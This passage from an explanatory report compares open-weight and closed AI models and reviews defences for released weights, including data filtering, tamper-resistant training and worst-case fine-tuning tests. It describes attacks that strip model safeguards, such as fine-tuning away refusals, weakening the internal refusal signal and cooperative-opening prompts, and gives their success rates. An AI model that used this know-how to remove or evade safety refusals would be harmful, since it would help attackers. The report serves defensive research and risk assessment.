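The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. In cybersecurity, the UK institute measured a gap of 4 months on short tasks and almost 7 on long simulated attacks, though it considers the second result weaker because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about 4 months behind.

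These estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, but a private user may not have the hardware to run the best open-weight models. On the index Mozilla used, the strongest open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the strongest that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Someone working alone on a gaming computer is much more than four months behind the best closed models, but a state agency with enough hardware to run the best open-weight models is not.

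### What closed safeguards are worth

The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. If a closed model gains an ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, that limit is six months.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how a head start of six months or less can help defenders. The Project Glasswing partners got the model in April 2026 and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, and in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The partners therefore had a head start of four to five months. Any flaw fixed in that time stays fixed after a model with similar abilities becomes openly available.

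But a head start only helps if the fixes reach users. Attackers can use a fix in public code to find the flaw it repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Attackers with open-weight models can also afford to try more often. The UK institute calculated that, at advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could run about 45 with DeepSeek.

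Even so, many people who could use an open-weight model don't. The missile group in Yemen and the bird flu researcher both kept using Claude after its safeguards blocked some of their requests. Convenience and quality evidently matter to people with bad or doubtful purposes too, and the company has a chance to notice those who stay on a monitored service.

In biology, defenders can't use the extra months to patch anything, but governments can still use them to prepare. The cybersecurity estimates also don't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology, as the UK institute notes about its own figures.

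### The case for publishing weights

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. It accused Chinese firms of training on American models' answers without permission. More than 70 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, responded with a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. By the end of that week, 235 had signed, including OpenAI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

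The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, closed models refused to help with Hugging Face's investigation. The companies also argued that open models make it easier for outsiders to find and fix weaknesses.

The UK institute, which doesn't sell models, also lists benefits of open-weight models. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending data to an AI company. A business can adapt one to its work and rely on it, because nobody else can change its copy or switch it off. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance in June, when Fable 5 became unavailable within hours.

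Some signatories also profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Google and Alibaba use open models to attract customers to their cloud services. Anthropic, which didn't sign, earns its money from closed models. The arguments on both sides should be judged on their merits, but these interests help explain who makes them.

A company can support open weights in general without supporting every release. OpenAI signed the letter in July, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. RedMonk notes a common reply, that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. This makes cybersecurity a stronger immediate worry than weapons, but it is less reassuring about a model that could troubleshoot the laboratory work.

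Developers often defend releasing a model by pointing out that similar ones are already available. This is often true, and each release also raises the baseline for judging the next. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, a competitor could release a model equally good at hacking and add little to the danger. Most of the responsibility falls on the first developer to release a model that capable, who can't use this defence.

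Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim about safety a few days later. He thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Research supports both sides. Qi, Guo and their colleagues needed the weights of models like Llama 2 to trace how refusals break. In 2023, Andy Zou and his colleagues used the same kind of access to find jailbreaks that also worked on GPT-4. Some of the UK institute's safety research needs the weights too, so a ban on publishing them would slow both attacks on safeguards and the study of them.

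## Building protection into released weights

Once a model's weights are published, the developer loses every safeguard that runs outside them, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, or train the weights to resist later changes. It can also attack its own model to find out how much harm a modified copy could do before deciding whether to publish.

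### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals does little for an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous material. The attacker would first have to teach the model that material, which takes more data and more work.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing dangerous material from training data. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, built several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text with most of the material on dual-use biology removed. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about topics that are harmless in themselves but close to bioweapons work. Some questions were too easy to guess, since always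 picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Their filter starts with a word list. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the listed words and go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then check the rest and keep the harmless ones, which takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main training data they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they used the classifier, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

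The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million fragments of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those added protections.

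The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and an attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than the computing time. The harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. If the researchers are right, filtering could stop a novice but only delay a state laboratory.

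### When the information is in the prompt

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the right biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A web search tool could supply the same text.

One reply is that an attacker who can find a paper doesn't need a model to repeat its contents. That is true of simple facts, but less true of the help OpenAI worries about most, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment.

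The team got better results by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Models with both protections mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to keep models from learning specialist knowledge, but not from learning harmful behavior. Other researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialist facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge. Leaving out virology papers may therefore keep a model from learning virology, but there is no equivalent set of documents to remove to prevent harassment or fraud.

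### What filtering costs

Filters remove some useful text along with the dangerous text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss by filtering individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, the most closely related subject. Both methods reduced medical ability equally, but filtering fragments reduced biology ability less, and only slightly.

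Their filter also became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. This is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger.

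Fragment filtering made the model better at recognising medical questions it should refuse, even though it left the model with less medical knowledge. After refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests, apparently because it only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But it struggled to tell one medical field from another, so a developer who filtered out several subjects might not be able to set different rules for each.

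Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini.

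A developer could also train the model to be worse at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of pretraining. Once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million fragments of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. Even the larger amount is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, or 0.01% of the pretraining text. In a longer attack, the method lost its advantage over fragment filtering on medical questions.

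These experiments used small models and mostly covered biology or medicine. Cybersecurity knowledge would probably be harder to filter because so much of it is dual use. Developers also differ in what they filter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a current open-weight model, removed personal data and sexual content from its pretraining text and left filters for "individual harms" to future work.

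### Training the weights to resist change

A developer that has already pretrained a model on unfiltered data can try to make its refusals hard to remove. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning at each training step and measures how harmful the model has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after the same attack.

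A self-destructing model goes further, because harmful fine-tuning is supposed to ruin it. The method known as SEAM relies on gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful examples moves the weights a small distance η against the harmful gradient. To a first approximation, the effect on ordinary tasks is:

*change in harmless loss ≈ −η (g<sub>harmless</sub> · g<sub>harmful</sub>)*

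SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative and the whole expression positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested two simple, well-known attacks that involve no training. One weakens the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and the other makes the model begin its answer cooperatively. The models still had their knowledge from pretraining, so the attacker only had to get past the refusals.

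Weakening the refusal signal worked much better than the cooperative opening. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, it raised the share of harmful answers from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the set of requests. With TAR, the share was lower, at 26% to 62%. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, which makes the attack look stronger than a single try would. But ten well-chosen variations achieved 85% of the full effect on average.

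TAR's better resistance came with a loss of ability so large that few developers would publish the resulting model. On a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama model scored 68.0% without either method, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called ART, which applies TAR's idea of rehearsal to this attack. During training, it simulates weakening the refusal signal and adjusts the weights so that the weakened model is still bad at producing harmful answers. Developers can combine it with other defences. The table shows how often the Llama model gave harmful answers after each kind of attack.

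| Protection | After harmful fine-tuning | After weakening the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against the attack it simulated but not against fine-tuning. Even with the best combination of defences, the model gave harmful answers to 43% of requests after one attack and 67% after the other. ART also made a smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on any of these defences to keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities.

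Results in this field are also hard to compare, because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of nine tampering attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. Developers have also started to accept that these methods are weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls pretraining filters one of the most durable defences available, and notes that ten unrelated training examples were enough to break leading methods for making a trained model forget. Tse works for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and some of the other contributors work for Z.ai.

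### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can't count on its safeguards surviving, so it needs to know what the model could do without them. Testing the released version can't show this. The published gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but a version that didn't refuse beat OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

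Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with a command line.

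The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and below human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

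According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which it would give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat or cause comparable harm through hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the company's own training methods hadn't achieved this. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

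The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Retraining the competitors would probably have made gpt-oss look less unusual. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so small steps can add up, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if each new model scored two points above the best existing one (an invented figure), every release would look minor, but after ten the public would have a model 20 points better. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, which is why the question about High capability matters.

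### How later tools overtake the test

A worst-case test only covers the attacks that exist when the developer runs it. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss: their training datasets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and an attacker could pretrain the model further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. All of these gaps get easier to fill as agent software improves and stronger models can write training data, so people can do more with the same weights over time.

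The reference points also change. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring in 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In December 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that its open-weight model Ergo had beaten GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models, on a coding test based on Amazon's own work. The developer of a model like that can't take much reassurance from a comparison with o3.

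Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests necessary before an open release. They recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, the training method, the model's tools or the form of release changes. They also want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no safeguard outside the weights can make up for a mistake. Their options for a borderline model include giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or offering the model through an API while the developer decides. This advice is sensible, though retesting after release can only reveal dangers in weights the developer has already given away.

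### Uses for closed models

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can train away its refusals, but can't easily add knowledge the model never had. Filtering the training data is therefore the best of these protections if the weights are stolen. It also helps a company that sells fine-tuning, because a customer who removes the refusals gets a model that knows less about causing harm.

Filtering also keeps the knowledge from honest specialists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could store dual-use material in a separate database and let the model read it only when a trusted user is asking. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use whatever is in the prompt, which is otherwise its main weakness.

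Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and directed most of what it learned about subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into them. Removing a module removed most of the related ability, about as well as filtering the training data would have. One training run could therefore serve five groups of users with different permissions, where filtering would need five runs. The method worked on models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the simulated attacker had only about half a million fragments of training text. A thief would have to steal the sensitive modules as well as the main model. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) worked better than filtering when some of the dangerous text was mislabeled, which is likely among billions of documents.

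Tamper-resistant training suits a fine-tuning service better than a public release, because the service's customers can train the model but can't edit its weights directly. But TAR still allowed harmful answers to half the requests after fine-tuning, and paying customers would notice the loss of general ability. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) may offer a more practical method, which teaches a model during pretraining to reflect on safety. With about 30 safety examples mixed into a harmful fine-tuning dataset, the model rarely complied with unsafe requests, while two comparison models complied more than 75% of the time. An attacker with his own copy of the weights would leave those examples out.

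Worst-case tests are also useful to companies with closed models, because they show what a thief or a malicious fine-tuning customer could make the model do. The results can help a company decide how heavily to guard the weights and whether to sell fine-tuning for that model. The company can repeat the tests as attackers' tools improve, and stop selling fine-tuning if the new results show it is too risky.
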